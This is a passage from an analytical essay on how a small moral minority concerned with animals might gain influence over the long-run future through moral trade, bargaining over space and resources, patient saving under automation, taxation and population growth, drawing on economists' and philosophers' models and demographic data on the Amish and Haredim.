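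This is a moral trade, an exchange that each side accepts because the result is better by its own moral view. Ord uses the term more broadly, for any trade that differences in moral views make possible. His definition also covers Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat, where she gets a better world and the stranger gets money.

Both sides give up least in such trades when each hardly cares about what the other wants. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) compares this to comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by exporting whatever they give up least to produce. For example, a vegetarian who doesn't mind which software she uses can agree to avoid proprietary programs for a year if an open-source campaigner avoids meat for a year. A minority therefore gains most from trades on issues where it cares a great deal and the majority cares very little.

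### The price of a concession

Suppose the 990 don't care about animals, and treating animals well would cost them 0.5% of their 990 units. Compensating them fully would take 4.95 units. The ten devoted people own 10 units between them, so they could afford this if each paid 0.495 units, about half of what she has. If good treatment cost the majority 5%, compensation would be 49.5 units, nearly five times what the ten own. They could still pay for about a fifth of the improvements, or more if they started with the cheapest.

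In general, if the minority holds a share s of all resources and the concession costs the majority a fraction c of its own, compensation takes c(1 − s) of all resources. The minority can't pay more than s, so c can't exceed s/(1 − s), which is about 1.01% for the ten. A small minority can therefore compensate the majority only for changes that cost the majority at most slightly more than a fraction s of its resources.

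The majority may also ask for more than its costs, since a payment of 4.95 units would only cover them. Any price between 4.95 and 10 units would leave the 990 better off, and the ten could afford it. If the 990 demand twice their costs, the ten pay 9.9 units and have 0.1 units left between them. If the 990 insist on three times their costs, the ten cannot pay and there is no deal, although both sides would have gained from a lower price.

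The price falls if the majority cares even slightly about the animals. If a reform costs 5% and the 990 would jointly accept a 4.5% loss for the animals' sake, the ten need to cover only the remaining 0.5%, which is again 4.95 units.

Conservationists already make purchases of this kind. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since. Norway also pays to protect the Brazilian rainforest through the Amazon Fund. Brazilians may value the forest too, but at their incomes they have more pressing needs, so Norway can afford their price. Pelc expects the two countries' valuations of the forest to converge as their incomes do, which would leave less room for such deals.

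### Getting more than a proportional share

A minority may not have to compensate the majority if the majority isn't sure of winning. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest for control of the first artificial general intelligence, in which the winner decides everything. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and both are equally likely to win, each has an expected value of 50.

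But the deep ecologists may care more about the variety of species and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Each side might value that deal at 60, and neither would risk losing everything.

Smaller factions can gain proportionally more. Tomasik also considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, and assumes that an outcome worth w to the welfarists is worth 100 − w²/100 to the ecologists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. It gives the welfarists about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists about 88 instead of 80. With the same formula, a faction with only a 1% chance of winning gets about 6 instead of 1, while its opponents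 get 99.6 instead of 99.

The weak faction does so well because the majority gives up almost nothing by granting its first few demands, which is true in the formula but may not be in a real dispute. This result also requires that the majority face some risk of losing. Once the 990 are firmly in control, they have no reason to make concessions to the ten, who must then give something up in return for whatever they want.

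### Dividing space and sharing it

Groups that want different places can divide space between them. Forethought's 2025 essay describes a case in which most people want a society like ours without its worst flaws, while a smaller group wants to maximize total welfare. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy, which it would hardly miss, to the smaller group. On Tomasik's round figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion of the roughly 200 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around us. Even if nobody went beyond the supercluster, the minority would get at least 99.8% of the stars.

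People can also trade when they differ in their attitudes to time and risk. Someone who wants resources soon, to help people alive today, can sell her claims on later resources. Someone who dislikes risk can sell her claim to a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

Dividing space suits people who want to create something, but it does little for people who want to stop something, because owning other galaxies doesn't let them prevent suffering in the Milky Way. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering rather than add happiness, should offer to give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled. In return, others would agree to use software that doesn't suffer, even where it is slightly more expensive. Negative utilitarians can offer nearly all of their share because they don't want to fill space with anything.

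The same resources can also satisfy two views at once if they are used to create what Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns half of all resources and thinks the hybrid is 90% as good as its own ideal. If they pool their resources to create the hybrid, each group gets 90% of the value it could have had by owning everything, instead of 50%.

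For the ecologists and welfarists, Tomasik suggests lifelike robot animals, or simulated wildlife that leaves out the computations that produce suffering. He admits that the robots would probably suffer a little and that some nature lovers would refuse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

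### When both sides always want more

Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade if both sides have linear preferences. In Tomasik's extreme case, one agent wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and the paperclip-maker has a two-thirds chance of winning everything. If they split all matter two to one, each gets exactly what it could expect from fighting. The staple-maker could ask for more if paperclips fitted inside its staples, but Forethought thinks such overlaps are unlikely when each view has one very specific best use for resources. People whose views sound alike may gain the least from trading with each other. For example, two people who want to fill space with worship of different gods would each do better to trade with an environmentalist.

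The altruists' prospects therefore depend on how many other people have linear preferences. Forethought guesses that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If that is right, and all ten altruists in the society of 1,000 have linear preferences, they would have 90 rivals who also always want more. The other 900 people would have preferences that can be satisfied.

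Those 900 might trade nearly all their claims on distant galaxies for resources that are closer or available sooner. Suppose they keep 9 of their 900 units. The 100 people with linear preferences then own 991 units, and if they share the purchases equally, the ten altruists end up with 99, raising their share of resources from 1% to about 10%. But each of their 90 rivals' shares grows by the same factor, and the ten have little to gain from bargaining with them.

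This tenfold increase depends on most people remaining satiable. Forethought notes that great wealth and long reflection might both lead more people to linear preferences. If everyone had them, the altruists would have nobody to buy from and would stay at 1%. The altruists also disagree about what is good, so those devoted to animals might control only a small part of the 10%. A group that starts as one person in a million would reach only 0.001% after a tenfold increase.

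It may therefore be better to bargain early, while most people still mainly want things that a modest share of resources can provide. Forethought adds that people who don't yet know what they will want after reflection may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure. Tomasik, however, thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow much larger, so an early deal might give it too little, as when a startup's founders sell too soon. But founders can also wait too long, as Groupon's did when the company turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

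### Whether people would agree and keep their word

Many people seem willing to make moral trades, at least in surveys. In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine giving $100 to their side in party politics or the abortion debate, and asked whether they would give it to a charity such as a children's hospital instead if an opponent did the same. In the party version 86% said yes, and in the abortion version 73%. In the last days of that year's presidential campaign, 83% of another 2,139 respondents, all Democrats or Republicans, agreed to a similar deal. Strong partisans were less willing (78%) than moderates (88%), which matters because devoted people have the most reason to trade.

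The money was imaginary, and real attempts have had mixed results. Repledge, a website meant to cancel out opposing donations in the 2012 presidential election, never made a trade. Websites for swapping votes between states did better in 2000 and 2004, when thousands of people used them to post offers. Small parties routinely trade votes. Ord notes that a single-issue party holding the balance of power can support several of the government's major bills in return for the one policy it cares about most. Such deals are probably the clearest current example of a minority gaining influence far beyond its size.

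Some people won't sell at any price. Tomasik notes that offering money for something people hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something else they hold sacred. Victoria's donations to the poor might therefore persuade people who would find cash insulting.

About a quarter of the people in Pelc's first survey said their main worry was that the other person would not keep the deal, the most common of the listed reasons. Ord points out that Victoria also has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. A deposit that Paul loses if he cheats could help with the worry about cheating. But a contract can't settle whether he would have given up meat anyway, because even Paul may not know.

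Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts iron-clad and negotiation very easy. That would remove much of the difficulty on Earth, but distance would still make agreements between galaxies hard to enforce. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster to its centre and back takes 110 million years. Whoever controlled a galaxy could break an agreement and destroy the inspectors, and nobody could rely on the animals to report the breach. Tomasik would prefer that the factions settle terms before anyone leaves, or send a mixture of factions to each galaxy so that they can watch one another.

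### Bans and concentrated power

A majority can also forbid what a minority values most. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban, although a minority values them highly and most people place little value on them. If voters who found digital minds distasteful banned them everywhere, the ten could lose nearly everything they hoped to create, even though the voters had no other plans for the distant galaxies. The ten might gladly pay to have the ban lifted, but they could do so only if the political system let somebody accept their offer.

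Bargaining also requires that someone in power hold the minority's view. If 1% of people are devoted to animals and one person chosen at random gains all power, there is a 1% chance that this person is devoted to animals. The chance that at least one person in power is devoted to animals rises to about 10% with ten people in power, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. For a view held by one person in a million, about the smallest minority Forethought considers, nearly 700,000 people would need to hold power for an even chance that at least one of them shares it. Real power-holders are not a random sample, and people who seek power may be less devoted to animals than most. Still, spreading power widely gives small minorities a better chance of being included and also makes joint funding more attractive.

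### Threats

People who will pay to protect animals also give others a reason to endanger them. Ord mentions a mild version, in which a man who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat, hoping someone will pay him to stop. Ord thinks such behavior could waste much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but is unlikely to make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good.

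Outright threats are harder to avoid because, unlike a trade, a threat can leave people worse off when they refuse it. One of the 990 could announce that he will mistreat a large number of animals unless the ten give him some of their resources. If they give in, he spends the resources on things they don't value. If they refuse and he carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the ten would think the world better if he had never been there.

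If suffering takes as few resources to create as an earlier section supposed, he could use his one unit to produce 1,000 units of suffering. The ten might hand over most of their 10 units to prevent that, but doing so would show 989 other people how to get money from them. MacAskill notes that threatening to cause harm generally gives more leverage than threatening to withhold something good, for the same personal sacrifice.

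Even a few executed threats could do enormous damage. MacAskill considers a future in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If good and bad weigh equally, 99 units of good minus 1 of bad leaves 98, compared with 100 if nobody had made threats. If bad weighs 100 times as much as good, 99 minus 100 leaves −1, so the whole future is worse than nothing. People who care mainly about suffering give it at least that much weight, or think no amount of happiness can make up for it. They are also poorly placed to threaten anyone in return, since they would hate to carry out a threat to create suffering.

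The law already punishes blackmail and threats of violence, but MacAskill doubts that it can objectively define every harmful threat. It isn't a crime for someone to ask a friend for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. In a society that gives programs no legal protection, threatening to run one that suffers might be just as lawful. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. It says it has not looked into the problem deeply, and that others publish little about it because publicity might encourage threats. It would still try hard to prevent them, even if that meant giving up a lot. For people who want less suffering and have little use for galaxies, an enforceable ban on such threats may be the best thing they could get in exchange for their share of space.

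## Whether patient savers end up owning most wealth

The ten devoted people can bargain only with what they own, which so far has been 1% of everything. They would own more if they saved while their neighbours spent. Christiano predicted in 2013 that altruists would end up with much more than 1% of resources for this reason. Someone who cares what the world is like in a thousand years has a reason to acquire resources and keep them, whatever she eventually wants to do with them, while someone who cares only about her own next few decades has a reason to spend. Christiano expected the same pattern in politics, where people who care about the next century can work on institutions instead of this year's votes, and in family size, which the next section discusses. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. He expected preferences about oneself to die off eventually and preferences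 about the distant future to dominate.

History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gave two reasons. Animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so those with short-sighted drives to multiply and acquire things spread instead. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values, and neither can charity founders, because new staff bring their own. He thought machine intelligence could remove both obstacles by letting each generation choose what the next one wants.

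### The most patient household

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different constant rates. He concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". A family with a discount rate of 3% values a benefit a year from now about 3% less than the same benefit today. It therefore saves to spend more later if its savings earn more than 3%, and runs down its wealth if they earn less.

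*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proved a version of this for an economy in which nobody can go into debt. The model has only one equilibrium in which nothing changes over time. In that equilibrium, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on their wages.

Suppose three households have discount rates of 2%, 3% and 5%. While capital earns more than 5%, all three want to save. Each additional machine adds less to output than the last, so the return falls as they save. The third household starts selling its capital once the return drops below 5%, and the second does the same below 3%. When the return reaches 2%, the first household owns all the capital and no longer wants to add to it.

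Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that if time runs continuously, the most patient household owns all capital after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The number of households is fixed. They live for ever, or care about their descendants exactly as they care about themselves.
- Their discount rates never change, and one household is strictly more patient than the rest.
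- Everyone correctly foresees all future wages and returns.
- Nobody can borrow, and nobody taxes or seizes capital.

Even then, the result can fail in models that divide time into separate periods. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

The assumption that people care about their descendants matters most here. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start their working lives with no capital and use up their savings before they die. Patient people then have more wealth in middle age, but wealth does not build up across generations, and each group's total capital stays constant indefinitely.

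### How long it takes

Mitra and Sorger's "finite time" could be a very long time. The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, gives a rough idea of how long. If group *i* has a share xᵢ of the total and grows at a rate fᵢ, and the average growth rate of the whole is f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A group's share rises if the group grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. Suppose there are two groups, and one grows faster than the other by a constant rate *d*. If the faster-growing group's share is x, its odds, x/(1 − x), grow as e^(dt). To go from a 1% share to 50%, the odds must rise 99-fold, which takes a time of ln(99)/d, or about 4.6/d.

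Savers' wealth grows at different rates because they spend different fractions of it. Suppose all income comes from capital, capital earns 5% a year, and the value people get from spending rises with the logarithm of the amount spent, as in an earlier section. Each person then spends a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her discount rate. If the ten have a discount rate of 2% and the 990 have one of 3%, the ten's wealth grows at 3% a year and the 990's at 2%, a gap of one percentage point.

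| Years | The ten's share, gap of 1 point | The ten's share, gap of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 460 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 920 | 99% | 2.5% |
| 4,600 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

In this example, the wealth of the 990 still grows by 2% a year, and only their share of the total shrinks. Hayashi, an economist at Glasgow, explains that if the return stays constant, everyone who is patient enough grows richer without limit, but if it falls as capital accumulates, all but the most patient eventually end up with nothing. The ten's influence through spending also lags behind their wealth. When they own half of everything, they do only 40% of the spending, because they spend 2% of their wealth each year and the others spend 3%.

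This process takes four or five centuries. Forethought points out that patient values won't have time to prevail this way if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last. It suggests that buying claims on later resources, as in the last section, could be much faster. In the example, the 990 would value a unit to be spent in 460 years at about a millionth of a unit today, and the ten at about a ten-thousandth. The ten could therefore buy such claims cheaply now, if anyone could enforce the contract for that long.

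A more awkward problem is that the ten would spend everything they can spare on animals, and money spent on hens today can't be invested, any more than money spent on holidays can. If they spend 5% of their wealth each year, on themselves and animals together, while the 990 spend 3%, their share falls from 1% to 0.14% in a century.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who care about the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient ones spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient have a first-mover advantage because they can spend their money on what they want now and leave the future to the patient. But a patient funder still does better than if he had to act less patiently, and the ratio between the two outcomes typically grows without limit as his share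 of the initial budget shrinks. Small patient minorities therefore have the most to gain from waiting, relative to their budgets, but the money they save does not help those who need it now, such as caged hens.

### Patient fanatics

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the replicator equation to test Christiano's argument. He starts with a population in which 1% are "aligned longtermists", who care strongly about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, and 99% are "shorttermists". If the longtermists' growth rate is 50% higher, he finds that they reach 10% of the population within 5 steps and 60% within 10, which follows from the equation. (A step can be a year or a decade, depending on how fast one thinks values spread.)

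Crawford reports that patient savers reach a 5% share within 7 steps if their growth rate is only 10% higher. It would actually take 16 or 17 steps, because the ratio of their share to everyone else's has to rise 5.2-fold.

His objection to Christiano doesn't depend on this case. Religious fanatics, ultranationalists and ethnic supremacists may also care intensely about the long run. Crawford adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8, against 1.5 for the aligned longtermists and 1 for everyone else. The longtermists' share rises to just over 20% after about eight steps and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Under the equation, the longtermists have about 1% by step 20.

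Money can produce the same pattern with much smaller differences. Suppose one of the 990 wants only to make his family as rich as possible for as long as possible, and spends 1% of his wealth a year. The ten still spend 2% and everyone else 3%. The ten's share peaks at about 14% after 345 years, when his family owns 43%, and then falls towards zero. In Becker's result, the single most patient household ends up with everything, so being more patient than most people isn't enough to keep a share of wealth in the long run.

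Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep growing faster than aligned longtermists forever, but argues that fanatical movements can spread very fast in frightened and unstable times, as Nazism did in the 1930s. However, Nazism had collapsed by 1945, and in the replicator equation a group's final share depends on its average growth over the whole period. An appendix to Crawford's own paper illustrates this. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% of the population each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, falling back to 0.8 in between, while the aligned longtermists start at 5% and grow steadily at 1.5. At every step one fanatical group grows faster than the longtermists, but each averages only 0.92, and after ten steps the longtermists make up about 95% of the population.

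Crawford also doubts that aligned longtermists would gain influence even without fanatics. They know how badly a drastic action could turn out and how uncertain their own values are, so they may hesitate where others don't. Someone with no interest in the distant future can still change it, as in Crawford's example of Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. This is a good objection to expecting careful people to win struggles for power, but a weaker one to the argument about saving, because reinvesting dividends takes little boldness.

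### What patient people save for

In Christiano's account, selection favours patient people regardless of what they want. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy beings and someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself should both begin by acquiring resources. The long-run future therefore depends on the mix of long-range aims that people start with.

Christiano thought that what people want beyond the near term would resemble the moral views they profess. He guessed that a future based on that mixture of views would be perhaps ten times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals. Forethought is less hopeful, because a person can be extremely patient on behalf of her own future self or a mistaken ideology.

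Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are patient, spending 2% of their wealth a year while everyone else spends 3%. These include the ten devoted to animals, and the other 90 are saving for their dynasties, monuments to themselves or the spread of a creed. The 100 own half of all wealth after 220 years and nearly all of it eventually. The ten's share never exceeds 10%, because the other 90's wealth grows just as fast.

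People who want to help others impartially have an extra reason to save, because a larger sum later can help more of them. But people moved by suffering they can see have a strong reason to spend now. The link between patience and concern for others therefore looks weak, and concern for farmed animals could easily go with less patience.

The argument may give more support to the modest preference of the 990, because one person can be patient about some things and not others. Suppose a woman's wealth earns 5% a year. She puts 0.1% of it in a trust for animals that reinvests all its returns, while she and her heirs spend 3% of the rest each year. The trust will be as large as the family fortune after about 230 years. She needn't care much about animals to do this. But she has to find trustees who will keep the money invested for two centuries, and animals get nothing until the trustees start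 to spend it.

### Heirs and mistaken investors

Real families don't live forever, and a thrifty parent can have an extravagant child. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, model this by having some people die in each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. In their model, patient people are still richer on average, but they no longer own all the wealth.

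How much this matters depends on how closely heirs resemble their parents. Suppose the ten have their one-point advantage over the 990, and each fortune passes to an heir every 30 years on average. The heir either shares the previous owner's habits and aims or is like a random member of the society, who has a 1% chance of being a patient saver for animals. Adding inheritance to the replicator equation gives the share of wealth that such savers hold in the long run.

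| Chance that an heir takes after the owner | Long-run share of patient savers for animals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 10% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% |

Below about 70%, heirs dissipate the wealth about as fast as patient savers accumulate it. A minority that wants to eventually own most wealth may therefore gain more from choosing reliable heirs or trustees than from saving slightly more.

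Evidence on heirs suggests that patience plays only a small part in who stays wealthy. Using Swedish records, Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, found that the average heir uses up her inheritance within a decade, while the inheritances of wealthy heirs remain intact. The difference came from the higher returns that wealthy heirs earned, since both groups changed their spending and work in similar ways.

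Mistaken beliefs can also cancel the advantage of patience. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a market in which an investor who saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when people can trade claims on every possible outcome, discount rates and beliefs alone determine who survives. Suppose the ten and the 990 bet against each other each year on an event whose true chance is 50%. The 990 know this, but the ten think the chance is 60%. If both sides bet in line with their beliefs, the mistake lowers the ten's growth by about two percentage points a year, twice what they gain from patience. People with a cause may be especially prone to such mistakes, for instance by overestimating how soon the public will give up meat.

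Accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival either if some of those trades are impossible. Over-optimistic investors can then push asset prices so high that well-informed people sensibly choose to consume more and save less, and so lose their share of wealth.

### Saving when machines do the work

Becker's result is about who owns capital, which has usually earned less than half of income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts capital's historical share in developed countries at 20 to 40%. If the ten owned all the capital and it earned 35% of income, they would receive about 36% of income, including their own wages. Accumulating more capital would probably reduce their share. A worker can use only so many tools, so more capital per worker has tended to lower returns and raise wages.

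Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this correction. If robots can do whatever workers do, they stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Almost everything would then eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save most, invest for long-run growth and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. Investing for long-run growth roughly means following the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. An investor who follows it takes more risk than a cautious one, but not enough to make eventual ruin certain.

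Patience is only one of those four advantages, and a small moral minority may lack the other three. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else. If those investments return one percentage point more than the ten can get, they cancel the ten's advantage from saving.

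Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100%. As long as machines aren't perfect substitutes for workers, it reaches 100% only if capital keeps accumulating for ever. For that to happen, new capital must always earn enough to cover depreciation and the return savers require, however much capital already exists. AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. If savers require a 3% return, new hardware would have to earn 33% a year for ever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70 or 80% of income. Albrecht seems right that 100% is an extreme case, but if the ten somehow came to own all the capital, 75% of income would be nearly as good for their purposes.

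In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the outcome also depends on how much AI can do. If some essential tasks still need people, inequality rises at first and then falls towards its earlier level. If AI can do everything, inequality necessarily increases.

The prospect of automation might also change who saves. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that know AI will displace their labour but not when. Even an impatient person has a reason to save if she expects her wages to disappear, so the gap between patient and impatient savers could narrow just before wealth matters most.

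AIs, rather than any human savers, may end up owning most capital. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay expects this to happen because rapid change will create new kinds of assets that AIs understand sooner than people do. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, and differences in patience among humans would hardly matter.

### Taxes, spending rules and seizure

The 990 have 99% of the votes and may not let the ten keep increasing their share of wealth for 460 years. An annual tax of 1% on the ten's wealth alone would cancel their advantage. Trammell and Patel think such redistribution could be easier in an automated economy, as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work.

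The tax has to be progressive to stop the most patient household from owning everything. Under a flat tax on capital income, that household still accepts the lowest return, so in Becker's model it still ends up with all the wealth. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, also ends in complete concentration. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

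Savers can escape such a tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and she invests all her returns in the second country, it will have twice as much of her capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax would work reliably, and that countries would find it hard to agree on one. Albrecht adds that even a global tax can't stop people from saving less. As long as production still needs workers, less capital means lower wages, so the tax could hurt the people it is supposed to help.

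Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. The best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future. A patient electorate would presumably tax the systems less at first and let them grow for longer.

Governments can also spread capital without taxing it. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which new people keep arriving with no wealth. The most patient people may still own everything, or less patient people may hold capital too. Public debt, a subsidy for capital or even a tax on wages can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

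A minimum spending rule would target patience directly. US foundations must already spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel suggest that a similar rule for individuals would stop determined savers from outgrowing everyone else. They think the existing 5% rule will mean little once returns are many times higher. A foundation could then spend 5% and still grow quickly, but its share of all wealth would depend on how much everyone else spends. If the ten put their wealth in a foundation that must spend 5% a year, and the 990 spend 3%, the ten's wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than the 990's, whether capital earns 10% or 100%.

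Expropriation is harder to plan for. A war that destroys the same proportion of everyone's wealth leaves shares unchanged, but a conspicuous fortune held by ten people with unusual opinions is an obvious target. If the ten face a 1% chance each year of losing everything, they have only about a 1% chance of still owning their fortune after 460 years. They could spread it across many countries to avoid losing it all at once, but if seizures still took an average of 1% of it each year, that alone would cancel their whole advantage.

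## How births and copying change the population's preferences

The ten could also try to increase their numbers. A state can tax or seize a fortune, but if the ten raise children who share their concern, those children will have votes, wages and children of their own.

If each adult in such a group has n children on average (half the number per woman) and a fraction r of those children keep its views, the group multiplies by nr in each generation. Suppose the ten double in each generation while the 990 only replace themselves. As with wealth, the ten must grow 99-fold relative to the rest to reach half of the total, which takes 6.6 doublings, or about 200 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

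If half of the children drop their parents' views, the group loses the advantage of having more children. Ten members have 20 children, but ten of those children join the majority, so only ten stay in the group. The table shows what share of the population a group that starts at 1% would have after ten generations, if women in the majority have two children each.

| Children per woman in the group | Children who stay | Majority's children who join | Share after ten generations |
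|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 85% | 0% | 77% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 3.8% |

In the third case the share levels off near 77%, because people who leave the group keep adding to the rest of the population. In the last case the group's members have no more children than anyone else, and half of those children leave. The group still grows at first, because 2% of the majority's children join it, and that is about 20 people, twice as many as the group began with. A small group can easily gain more members by persuading other people's children than by having its own.

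### Two groups that have grown through births

The Amish, a North American Christian group that restricts its use of modern technology, come close to the third case. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Their families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson, a researcher at Penn State, found an average of 6.1 children per woman in data on more than 263,000 Amish people. He found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years, so almost all of the growth comes from births.

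Elizabethtown College says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate it would pass the present US population of about 340 million in a little under 200 years. But growth since 2017 implies a doubling time of 22 years, and growth over the last year alone implies 28. One year's estimate may be misleading, but if the population doubled every 28 years, it would take about 270 years to reach 340 million.

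Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are already numerous enough to affect national politics. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million of them, or 12.9% of the population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million, or 14.3%. The two main Haredi parties won 8.2% of the vote in 1992 and 14.1% in 2022, although one of them also attracts voters from outside the community. Births affect the vote only after a delay, and more than half of all Haredim are under 19.

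According to Regev and Miletzky, Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, and other Jewish women in Israel have 2.3. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, and 1.5% of other young Jews join it. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* similarly finds that 13.3% leave, and that people from national-religious homes are about five times as likely to join as people from secular homes. A strict group may therefore recruit mainly from people already close to it.

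These departures slow Haredi growth from 3.85% a year to 3.45%. After 40 years, the Haredi population would be about 5.1 million instead of 5.9 million. A fall in fertility could matter more. Regev and Miletzky project that if Haredi women averaged five children instead of 6.2, there would be 3.8 million Haredim in 2065, making up 18% of Israel's population instead of 23%.

### Forecasts that births would win

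The political scientist Eric Kaufmann expected much faster change. In a 2009 talk, described in the Belfer Center's *Demographic Projections Predict Fundamentalist Populations Surpassing Secular Counterparts*, he predicted that religious conservatives would gain on secular people by having more children, without mass conversions. He had a good historical example in conservative Protestants, who made up little more than a third of white American Protestants born in 1900 but almost two-thirds of those born after 1975. Only a quarter of that change came from people switching churches.

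Kaufmann also predicted that the Haredim would form a majority soon after 2050. New Security Beat reports the narrower claim that they would be a majority of Israeli Jews by 2050. Neither prediction now looks likely. The official projection is that the Haredim will make up 24.4% of Israel's population by 2050, and the Israel Democracy Institute expects about 22%. Even in Regev and Miletzky's fastest scenario, they would be only about 30% of Israel's Jews in 2065.

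Juniewicz (2022), in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, checked the predictions in Kaufmann's 2010 book and found that growth had slowed in most of the groups Kaufmann described as fast-growing. One forecast Kaufmann cited put the number of Mormons at 63 million by 2080, assuming membership would grow by 30% a decade. It grew by less than 20% between 2010 and 2020, and the church recorded 94,000 new children in 2019, down from 121,000 in 2010. The share of Americans with no religion was predicted to rise from 16% to 25% by 2050, but had already reached 25% when Juniewicz wrote.

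Religious families in France have had more children than secular ones since the eighteenth century, yet France has become far less religious. This is probably the best evidence that persuasion can outpace births for centuries, but it doesn't show that persuasion always will. Juniewicz found that the main exceptions to the general decline in religion were the Amish and the Haredim, who both keep their children in separate schools and communities.

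The Amish may be getting better at keeping their children. One of Juniewicz's readers cited an article by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who put the share leaving at 18–24% in the past and 10–15% more recently. Harpending and Cochran think the decline is partly genetic, because in each generation the people least suited to Amish life leave and take their genes with them. Juniewicz replied that these departures might select for conformity and community spirit rather than for wanting children. In that case, the whole community could start having smaller families if farmland became too expensive. Another reader suggested that young Amish people might simply find the outside world less attractive than they used to.

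### If fertility itself runs in families

Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that selection will raise birth rates even without separate communities. They assume that genes account for 30% of the variation in how many children people have, the middle of the range found in studies of twins and families.

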